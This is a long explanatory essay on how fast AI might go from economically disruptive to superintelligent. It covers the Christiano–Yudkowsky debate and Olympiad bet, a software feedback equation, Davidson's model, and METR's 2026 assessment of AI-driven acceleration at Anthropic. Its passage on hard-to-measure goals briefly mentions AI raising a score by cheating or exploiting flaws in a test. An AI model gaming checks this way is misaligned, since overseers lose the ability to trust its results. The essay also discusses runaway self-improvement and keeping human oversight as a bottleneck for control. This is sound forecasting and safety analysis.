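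Christiano said that one historical case of this with large economic effects would shift his view a little, and that he would shift it a lot if such cases were common, but he knew of none. The person who raised the objection suggested some candidates, including MP3 audio compression and the fast Fourier transform, which is used throughout signal processing. He conceded, however, that large gains are rare on problems many people care about, because once a method is close to the best possible, there is little left to gain.

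The writer niplav suspects that many algorithms remain undiscovered, but notes that the surprising ones are usually "galactic", meaning faster only on problems too large to arise in practice. Such an algorithm would not cause a jump in what AI can do.

### Generality and understanding

The jump might instead come at a threshold of generality, above which a system can eventually learn to do almost anything. Christiano thinks the first general systems will be weak, because if generality is so valuable, designers will accept more expensive or slower systems to get it early. He thinks it is misleading to picture AI as a person with a handicap that shrinks every year, whose other abilities are already formidable when the handicap disappears and the AI becomes general.

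Yudkowsky finds this very plausible but thinks it falls well short of what Christiano needs to show. The first general AI might be less intelligent than a person and still write code, do exact arithmetic and think far faster than any early human could. Its makers could then give it a hundred times as much computing power. Christiano needs several years between that system and superintelligence, long enough for world output to double, and an argument about how generality first appears doesn't show that the gap will be that long. The criticism is fair, because Christiano has given much stronger reasons for the order of events than for the length of time between them.

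The If Anyone Builds It page adds that we don't know how far AI is from such a threshold, because we don't know exactly what enabled our ancestors to cross theirs. AI might therefore cross it suddenly, but that is no reason to think that systems just short of the threshold will be useless, and early disruption depends on those systems.

Understanding might also "click", meaning that an AI might go from grasping very little to grasping nearly everything because facts about the world are so interconnected. Christiano wrote that he did not yet understand this argument. Yudkowsky said it was not quite his argument. He thinks a set of skills selected for one purpose turned out to serve many others. But he saw something like a click in language models, since GPT-3 seemed to acquire a whole range of abilities at once that GPT-2 lacked.

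That example led to a dispute about what counts as gradual. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts Matthew Barnett's point that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on a standard measure of how well models predict text. The writer Gwern replied that the measure couldn't be used to predict when useful abilities would appear, and that nobody in 2015 could have said that interesting behaviour would begin at around a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and become impressive at around a hundred billion. The essay gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

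Christiano responded that if text prediction is the wrong thing to track, Yudkowsky could pick another measurable effect, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, and Christiano would forecast gradual change in that too. This makes his view testable, at least for effects that somebody measures. But total revenue depends on many abilities, so it could rise smoothly while one dangerous ability appeared without warning.

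### The 2021 debate

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to turn their disagreement into predictions in an online chat that lasted about two hours. Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in one field after another. Once AI contributed about as much as people in a field, he expected its impact there to take roughly a year to double, rather than weeks. He also estimated that annual spending on AI research was about $10 billion, and expected it to reach something like trillions before superintelligence.

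Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. In his view, regulation blocks small improvements in modern economies, and only cleverness great enough to get around it is rewarded. A better design for a house or an aircraft achieves little if nobody may build it. He therefore expected most weaker AI to have modest economic effects, whatever it could do in a laboratory.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on more than the tone of their argument suggests. Both expected AI to keep improving in the near term and tended to forecast its progress by extending existing trends. Yudkowsky summarized his own story as business as usual until the world abruptly starts to end, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Christiano accepted that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research for some unrelated reason and then one day changed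 their minds. Yudkowsky accepted that a year of 10 percent world economic growth, clearly caused by AI, would look much more like Christiano's story than his own.

Neither side was certain. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30 percent by his output test. Kokotajlo put it at about 85 percent by that test and at 70 percent in the looser, intuitive sense. Yudkowsky gave no number, but he endorsed a summary in which his colleague Rob Bensinger put the chance of the four-year doubling coming first at "far less than 30%".

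Bensinger's reason was that too many conditions have to be met. AI must become able to double world output without leading to superintelligence within four years. People must choose to build that AI and use it widely, and regulators must let them. If five conditions were independent and each had a 75 percent chance, all five would hold only 24 percent of the time. But these conditions are not independent. If AI improves gradually and profitably, companies will build it, sell it and press governments to allow it, so the chance of meeting every condition should be higher than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests.

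Onlookers moved slightly towards Yudkowsky. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, forecasters on Metaculus gave Christiano's version a 69 percent chance after the debate, about 4 points less than before. In an informal survey scored from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky), the median answer rose from 5 to 7.

### The Olympiad bet

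Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one disagreement that would be settled soon, about whether an AI could reach gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad is an annual contest for school students with six problems, and solving five usually earns gold. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave less than an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would reach gold standard at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent. Christiano also gave less than a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, for which Yudkowsky gave no figure.

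Christiano's first reaction had been much lower, about a 1 percent chance of an AI winning gold in 2024. He then went through ten past Olympiads and imagined how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do. Gold looked out of reach in four of them and tough but possible in another four, and he could picture a machine winning it in the remaining two. Four correct answers were enough for gold in some years, and an AI would get several attempts, so it might win with a lucky set of problems.

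They bet credibility instead of money. Christiano had given an AI winning gold a probability of 8%, and the other forecaster had given it 16%. When an AI won, the other forecaster's weight relative to Christiano's doubled (16 / 8 = 2), a gain of one "bit" of credit. If no AI had won, Christiano's relative weight would have grown only about 1.1 times (92 / 84). Christiano added that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, so observers could reasonably change their minds by less than these ratios imply.

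AI reached silver-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad in 2024, and systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold in July 2025. The deadline in Yudkowsky's bet with Christiano was somewhat unclear. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the bet, explains that Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, but the final definition required an AI built before the Olympiad. Yudkowsky won the bet, as the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result.

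In 2022, Christiano said that losing the bet might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent. It might also raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social decisions limit progress more than slow, smooth scaling does. If a determined laboratory can advance that fast in a neglected field, a jump elsewhere is more plausible.

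He had also listed questions that losing the bet would not settle. Investment in theorem proving had been low, so a gold medal was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and the subject had little economic importance, so the bet did not test his claim that investors put a lot of money into valuable abilities well before superintelligence. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely, giving it a little more than 16 percent.

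AI's progress to gold also looks more gradual than the bet's yes-or-no form suggests. By early 2022 OpenAI had a program that could solve two Olympiad problems. AI reached silver standard in 2024 and gold a year later, crossing the range of talented human competitors in a few years. Christiano expects intermediate results like these to come before stronger ones, but he had thought progress this fast was very unlikely.

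### The record of language models since then

Christiano's best evidence comes from programming. When the two men talked, OpenAI had just introduced Codex, an early coding model. Christiano considered it almost useless and predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants" that would speed up programming a great deal before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if it took a massive leap in two. Since then, companies have sold a long series of coding models, each more useful than the last. People found the weaker versions worth building and paying for, as Christiano's argument requires.

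Christiano's revenue estimate for Codex was too cautious, however. He suggested that it might reach less than $10 million a year and then double annually, which would give at most $320 million after five doublings. AI coding tools now earn far more than that. Yudkowsky also thought the high profit margins of the chipmaker Nvidia fitted badly with Christiano's picture of a competitive industry. Christiano expected competitors to erode the company's lead, but Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world. A large lead can evidently last for years even when competitors can see how much there is to gain, which makes it more plausible that one AI developer could also pull far ahead.

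AI spending has moved closer to what Christiano predicted. AI now attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year, though much of that pays for data centres and chips, and research spending has not reached the trillions he expected before superintelligence. If it reaches that level before superintelligence arrives, Yudkowsky's model will have failed on a point he committed to in advance.

AI has proved famous mathematical conjectures, yet world output still grows at about 3 percent a year. In 2021, many people would have expected a machine capable of such proofs to have had large economic effects already. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that AI can have impressive abilities without a comparable economic impact, although Christiano had also said that AI could win an Olympiad gold well before it had any massive economic effect.

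Today's uneven systems already satisfy the first premise in its weaker form. It is still unclear whether their successors can transform the world before superintelligence arrives. In 2021 Christiano offered to bet that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before AI caused a catastrophe. He thought this very likely, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve. If AI clearly caused such growth, that would support Christiano's view, but he noted that it might come too late to be of much help.

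## How automated AI research could speed up progress, and what could hold it back

How long it takes to get from disruptive AI to superintelligence depends largely on whether people or AI systems do AI research. Companies now improve their systems mainly by paying people to find better methods, though AI already helps. If AI could do all of that work, each improvement would help produce the next. The possibility of this software feedback loop is the main argument for the second premise, that AI will pass through the uneven range in years or less.

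The loop might also slow to a stop, because improvements get harder to find as a field matures. Growth economists use a simple equation to weigh increased research against this growing difficulty.

### The feedback equation

Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much AI can do with a fixed amount of computing power, and let E be research effort. Then:

dS/dt ∝ E^λ · S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which efficiency rises. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. Doubling their number doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays constant, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.4 times as long as the one before.

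While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E depends on S, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting S in place of E and dividing by S gives the growth rate:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if the ratio λ/β, usually written r, is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1. Over the long run, efficiency doubles r times each time research effort doubles.

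Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. The table shows how long ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, would take. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from data.

| r | λ | Length of the tenth doubling | All ten doublings | All ten if automation first multiplies effort by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 3 months | 45 months | 11 months |
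| 1 | 0.5 | 6 months | 60 months | 19 months |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 11 months | 84 months | 33 months |

With r at 1.2, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into about 90 months, so the equation must eventually stop holding. Real software must have some maximum efficiency, so r has to drop below 1 at some point. An "explosion" in this sense is a period of acceleration that ends, and the equation does not show how far AI would get before then.

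The last column of the table adds a one-off speedup that the other columns omit. When AI takes over research, effort starts to grow with S, but it also jumps, because a company that employed a few thousand researchers can now run the equivalent of tens of thousands. If human researchers had reached the six-month pace and automation multiplies effort by ten, progress becomes 10^λ times as fast, which is about 4 times in the first row and 2.5 times in the last.

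Even if r is 0.8, so that each doubling takes longer than the last, AI would then make as much progress in under three years as people would make in five at their old pace. The size of the initial jump may affect the time between disruptive AI and superintelligence as much as whether r exceeds 1, which is the focus of most of the debate about software explosions.

### Davidson's model of 2023

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy included the loop in a model of the whole economy to estimate the length of takeoff, which he defined as the time between AI being able to readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and 100 percent. The 20 percent starting point is somewhat arbitrary, but AI might reach 5 percent through a single success such as self-driving vehicles, and by 50 percent it might already be transforming the world. At 20 percent, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to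 a world economy of $100 trillion, because roughly half of output pays for labour. Davidson thought the figure was below 1 percent when he wrote the report.

He described takeoff in terms of distance and speed. The distance is the extra effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, that developers need to train the more capable AI. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. The speed depends on the product of three things: software quality, computing power per dollar, and the dollars a developer spends on its largest training run.

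Davidson built up his estimate in stages:

- With human investment alone, effective compute at first grows about fivefold a year. Growth falls to about 2.5-fold once developers can no longer devote a larger share of the world's AI chips to one training run. At the average pace, the journey takes 8 years.
- A more careful treatment of human investment, with more bottlenecks, lengthens it to 12 years.
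- Letting AI do a growing share of the research and of other work shortens it to 5 years.
- Running the model many times with different assumptions gives a median of about 3 years. Very large distances drop out when AGI is easy to train, and AI may find research easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

In this model, automation takes 7 years off a 12-year takeoff, but results vary widely. Takeoff lasted less than 10 months in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The shortest takeoffs came mostly from cases in which the distance was small and developers could cross much of it by giving one training run a larger share of existing chips. In some of these cases, AI had also automated much of AI research before takeoff began. When Davidson measured takeoff from 20 to 100 percent of AI research tasks instead, the median rose to 4.3 years.

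He expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year, because AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. Adding this to the median takeoff gives very roughly four years from AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work to superintelligence. That is enough time for some industries to change a great deal, though the fastest tenth of cases would leave far less.

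Davidson listed many of the model's large gaps. He assumed that some amount of computing power would have been enough to produce AGI with 2020 methods. He did not treat data and training environments as separate inputs, and he left out delays in training and releasing systems. To allow for such gaps, he widened his personal forecast to a 10 percent chance of a takeoff shorter than about four months and a 10 percent chance of one longer than twenty years.

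His median year for AGI was 2043, later than many forecasters now expect. In the Open Philanthropy model, takeoff is faster if AGI is easier to build, because less progress is needed to reach it and developers can still add spare chips to the largest training run. An earlier AGI would therefore be a reason to lower the three-year median for takeoff, unless developers have already used up that spare capacity.

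### Estimates of r

In 2025 Davidson and another researcher, Daniel Eth, compared the speed of software progress in several areas of computing with the growth in research effort behind it, to see whether r exceeds 1. If efficiency doubles 1.2 times while effort doubles once, r is 1.2. They concluded that r was probably above 1, meaning that software had been improving faster than effort had been growing. Davidson's central estimate that year was about 1.2, with a range from roughly 0.4 to 3.6.

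The speed of progress varies widely across that range. With β at 0.5 and a first doubling of six months, ten doublings take about fifteen years if r is 0.4 and about twenty months if r is 2. The central estimate is so close to 1 that a modest error in the data could change the prediction from acceleration to slowdown.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error) and language models. The estimates fall on both sides of 1, with much of the probability above it. According to the essay, an explosion is plausible at face value and hard to rule out, but the available measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

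One difficulty in estimating r is that AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips over the same years. Some of the progress credited to the researchers may have come from the larger experiments that the extra chips allowed. If so, the estimates are too high for a world in which the number of automated researchers soars and the number of chips stays the same.

### Diminishing returns and Naam's case

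The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the feedback loop of AI improving AI is far too weak to produce runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and is superhuman in some narrow areas. But he argues that real research is harder than the tasks used to test AI, that impressive gains on paper bring sharply diminishing benefits, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources.

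He adds that better AI may be necessary just to keep progress from slowing. In that case, AI could do more and more of the research without visibly speeding it up. For example, if problems become twice as hard every year and AI doubles researchers' productivity every year, the field keeps moving at the same pace.

The equation already accounts for diminishing returns through β, so the disagreement is about how large they are. If Naam's measure of strength works like r, with 1 as the level at which the loop sustains itself, his estimate corresponds to an r between 0.1 and 0.2. Ten doublings would then take 23 to 30 years on the assumptions in the table. That value of r is well below the bottom of Davidson's range, so either one of them has badly misread the evidence or they are measuring different things.

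In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam also questions whether many AI agents working in parallel would become dramatically more capable. In the equation, this means doubting that λ is large. If λ is 0.5, a million agents make progress about 32 times as fast as a thousand. If λ is 0.2, they are only about 4 times as fast, and most of the one-off speedup from automation disappears as well.

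Naam admits that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data could change his mind. He wrote in September 2026, before METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating work at Anthropic. He also expects AI to keep improving very fast by the standards of almost any other technology, because people and money will continue to drive it. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, doubts the dispute matters much in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way.

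Naam's scepticism about an explosion matters for early disruption because a weaker loop would mean a longer interval, which would support the fourth premise.

Lambert (2026), who works in the field, similarly thinks in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but will not cause a fast takeoff. He expected a year or more of rapid progress at the leading companies because coding assistants have made very hard engineering problems approachable. He found it hard to name the tasks that language models would master next, outside programming and using computers through text commands.

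### Computing power for experiments

Automated researchers need chips both to run and to test their ideas, usually by training models. A million brilliant researchers sharing one data centre may spend most of their time waiting for results.

The equation can show how much this might matter. Suppose research effort depends equally on thinking and on experiments, so that E is the square root of their product. If software efficiency doubles and the number of experiments stays the same, E grows only 1.4-fold, which halves the effective value of r. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and ten doublings take about ten years instead of under four.

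The reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can train twice as many such models. Thinking and experiments then both grow with S, and r returns to 1.2. Better researchers may also waste fewer experiments by choosing informative ones and stopping failures early.

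How far more efficient training could speed up research depends on how large the experiments need to be. If AI can learn most of what it needs from small models, efficiency gains help a great deal. But if methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, researchers have to test them near full scale. Those tests tie up a large part of a company's chips even as software improves, because the company keeps using its efficiency gains to build more capable models. The past offers limited guidance, since chips and researchers have always increased together. The possible need for tests near full scale seems the strongest reason to doubt that software alone could carry AI to superintelligence in a few months.

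### Training time

A new method improves the AI researchers only after a company trains a model with it. Suppose a major training run takes three months. In the fastest case in the table, with r at 1.2 and a tenfold jump in effort, the first doubling takes six weeks and the tenth takes about three and a half weeks. All ten would take eleven months, which is enough time for fewer than four consecutive training runs. The researchers would therefore improve in a few large steps, and the doublings would come more slowly than the equation implies.

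Developers have ways around this. They can improve an existing model without starting again, by training it further, giving it better tools or making it cheaper to run. They can also use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. After a fourfold gain, a company that used to train for twelve weeks can match its old model in about three, or train for six weeks with twice the old effective compute and get a better model.

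Training time is therefore a problem mainly for the most extreme forecasts. If a doubling takes six months or a year, a three-month training run is a tolerable delay. Going from human level to superintelligence within weeks would require either very short training runs or large gains from models that already exist.

### Goals that are hard to measure

AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as proving a theorem or making a program run faster. A computer can check parts of AI research this way, but someone also has to decide what counts as better AI.

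The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks enough of AI research is easy to check. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field soon after that, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027.

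*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) argues that narrow progress in AI leads to general progress. It agrees with a sceptical reader that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a problem that defeated mathematicians for decades but cannot work as a video editor. However, it is also far better than GPT-3 at almost everything, including work that neither does well. The article predicts that automated research will produce as much progress in a single year as there was between those two models, after which AI would be general in the way that people are.

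That progress took about six years, so Patel needs research to go about six times as fast. If λ is 0.5, a sixfold speedup takes 36 times the research effort, which automation might well provide. But much of the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 came from larger training runs on far more chips. If a company cannot increase its number of chips as much within a year, better software has to make up the difference.

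Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argued that before AI can improve a score, someone has to define one that AI cannot raise by cheating or exploiting a flaw in the test. She thought turning vague concepts into such measures was most of the work of building AGI, and objected that Patel had assumed AI would simply do it.

Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast AI masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on pre-1700 writing can work out general relativity. He adds that methods that succeed on one narrow test often work elsewhere. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, to improve machine translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. Researchers first developed reasoning models on school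 mathematics and simple programming.

This history is better evidence than the list of tests. AI could become excellent at unfamiliar video games without becoming a good manager or doctor, and Gwern's objection from the GPT debate still applies that you can't tell from a model's skill at predicting text when useful abilities will appear. The transformer and the reasoning models, by contrast, spread far beyond the problems people developed them for. But it was people who noticed that these methods were promising and decided where to try them next. The dispute is over whether AI can acquire that judgement quickly.

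Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. Machine learning specialists can do both without expertise in any other subject, so AI that automates their work could presumably do the same. However, the study concerns pre-training, and the data that would teach AI to run a factory or negotiate a contract may not exist yet.

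### Bodkin's model

In November 2026, Ron Bodkin's *AI Takeoff* estimated how much this could slow progress. With the help of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, he built a model in which research goes through three steps. First, researchers try ideas in small experiments. Next, they run the best idea at full scale, where only some of the gain carries over, a share he calls transfer. Finally, the improvement in the measured score produces real value, in an amount that depends on what he calls validity.

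A researcher with good taste can improve both transfer (whether a small result carries over to a full-scale run) and validity (whether a score measures what matters), but taste about validity is harder to learn. A full-scale run shows whether a small result carried over, so AI gets regular feedback on transfer. A misleading score might look like success until people have used the system in the world.

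Bodkin adapted a model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which AI's research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. A standard deviation measures how far people typically differ from the average. He kept that rate for judgement about transfer but lowered it to 0.5 for judgement about validity. In his version, two years of progress at that pace improve AI's judgement by 6 standard deviations on transfer and 1 on validity.

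With this change, the top-expert milestone, TED-AI, arrives in February 2029. If validity improves at the faster rate, TED-AI arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures median of July 2027. Slower improvement in this one skill delays the milestone by 20 months. Both dates assume that computing power grows by about 180 percent a year regardless of AI progress. Bodkin considers this assumption reasonable over about two years unless the markets crash.

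He assumed the rate of 0.5, so the model cannot show that AI will be slow to learn this kind of judgement. In the model, though, a sixfold difference in how fast AI learns it need not delay TED-AI by decades, because the rest of the research keeps accelerating and makes up for much of the weakness.

The kind of delay matters as much as its length for early disruption. A shortage of chips would slow most AI abilities together. Slow progress in judgement that is hard to check would hold back the last abilities AI needs to surpass experts, while programming, mathematics and other easily checked skills could keep improving. The world would then have an extra year or two of AI that was extremely strong but still uneven.

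Bodkin also cites Tom Reed's argument that, for most fields other than programming, the data needed for superintelligence will become available only as people deploy AI throughout the economy. If Reed is right, weaker AI would have to be widely used before superintelligence arrives, and a company could not skip that stage by keeping its models in the laboratory.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, expects less of a delay. He argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that critics mistake its weaker performance for slow improvement. Tasks vary in how hard they are to check, so the usual training methods still work on the harder ones but take longer, and some skill carries over from the easier ones. He thinks four more years of existing trends would probably produce AI that is superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks. A more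 efficient learning algorithm could shorten that to as little as a year.

Todd and Bodkin both think that hard-to-check work delays superintelligence without preventing it. Todd lists research taste among the few skills that may be improving more slowly than average, and a lag of a couple of years is about as long as the delay in Bodkin's model. But if AI research is otherwise moving very fast, two years could be most of the time before superintelligence.

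### The work that people keep

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, expects the human contribution to last longer. People can hand work to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it as a task. But a job also includes work between those tasks that is essential and hard to formalise, so he thinks humans would remain a bottleneck even if AI could do every specified task.

Narayanan points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. Companies release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are better off. People had expected output to explode and engineers to become obsolete. Narayanan also worries that researchers who all use similar models will come up with similar ideas, so that each becomes more productive but the field as a whole does not speed up.

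His argument holds arithmetically for as long as people keep some of the work. If AI did nine tenths of the research instantly and people needed as long as before for the remaining tenth, progress could be at most ten times as fast. If people kept a fifth, the limit would be five times. But even a fivefold speedup would fit five years of progress into one, and a bottleneck would not hold progress back for long if AI gradually learned to remove it. Software engineering is also an imperfect guide, since a company can sell only as much software as customers want, whereas AI companies' demand for better models is almost unlimited.

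People could also deliberately keep human involvement as a bottleneck. Narayanan thinks this is essential for staying in control, and that regulators should worry more about research done without people than about how much computing power a developer uses. Similarly, in Bodkin's model, researchers divide their time between carrying out work, judging experiments and overseeing AI agents. If companies required people to understand and answer for the results, that would add to their work and slow AI progress further.

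The remaining disagreement is narrower than the rhetoric suggests. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and the economist Ege Erdil discuss whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, puts it at about 20 percent. Both consider even 20 percent high enough to require a plan.

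## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

If AI is already speeding up AI research, the leading companies' models should be improving faster than they used to. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checking whether this was happening. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. This finding is the best direct evidence for the second premise, that AI will pass through the uneven range in years or less, though outsiders can check only part of the evidence.

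### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

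The main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index built by the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on how METR analyses the scores, and other choices give anything from 1.1, hardly any speedup, to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Based on all the evidence it saw, METR settled on about twice the earlier pace but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

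The result depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a steady rate of progress, apart from a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos. Adding the latest internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and a single jump no longer fits the data. A lasting change of pace matters much more for the second premise than a single jump, which might never be repeated.

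The index covers well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely progress on them tracks real-world ability. In a March 2026 study from METR's *Notes*, a series of informal research updates, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard programming benchmark's tests. Anthropic's models also now solve many of the benchmark problems, which leaves less room to measure further gains.

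Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. Readers cannot see several key intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the removed evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR also writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

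METR also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through, which would have covered how the company divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. It disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

On the other hand, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result is more credible because it surprised people who follow the subject closely.

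Anthropic's estimates were not far from METR's. In August it published a document describing a large speedup from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document had a central estimate just below 2x, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

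METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speedup, perhaps about 80 percent. This is the least certain of its main conclusions, and the reasoning behind it is among the material Anthropic removed. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, so for now the speedup comes from people working with AI. Researchers did describe "signs of life" that suggest AI might soon make such contributions by itself.

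### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling output

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a company would not make progress twice as fast if AI made every researcher twice as productive. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the removed evidence.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Faster research directly increases only the second source of progress. If each source normally contributes one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four while growth in training compute stays the same requires three units from better methods, so research has to go three times as fast. If methods normally contribute two units and compute one, doubling the total from three to six requires five units from methods, or 2.5 times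 as much as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

Finding better methods takes experiments as well as people. If research speed is the square root of the product of labour and experiments, tripling it with the same experiments takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 times the research speed would then take 4 to 9 times the labour.

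She then allows for faster research using up the easy improvements sooner, so that keeping up the new pace takes more and more help from AI. She thinks the necessary boost to labour may be about tenfold after several months at that pace, though she stresses that this is very uncertain. She compares a tenfold boost to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, rather than to each having the output of a ten-person team, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done.

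The tenfold figure assumes that AI produced the speedup without much help from extra experiments. Tadepalli (2026) doubts this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. When researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to give them more computing power, because otherwise they would have to wait to test their new ideas. METR's finding about training compute does not settle the question, since a company can expand the computing power it uses for experiments without making its main training runs grow any faster.

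Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling the speed of progress through labour alone would take about 7.4 times as much labour. If compute for experiments grew in step with labour, tripling both would be enough. Labour would then account for less than half of the extra speed, because tripling labour alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. Tadepalli similarly concludes that AI accounts for less than 50 percent of Anthropic's acceleration.

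His argument depends on how much Anthropic expanded its experiments, and an incentive to expand them is weak evidence that it did so in full proportion. But if he is right, the recent pace is a poorer guide to the software feedback loop. Better AI can produce more research labour on the same chips, but a company has to buy or reassign chips to run more experiments, and it cannot keep adding chips at an increasing rate for long.

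### What happens to individual researchers

A tenfold boost to labour should be obvious to the people getting it, and according to Cotra, Anthropic staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold from internal models. But people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools from early that year, yet they believed the tools had made them faster.

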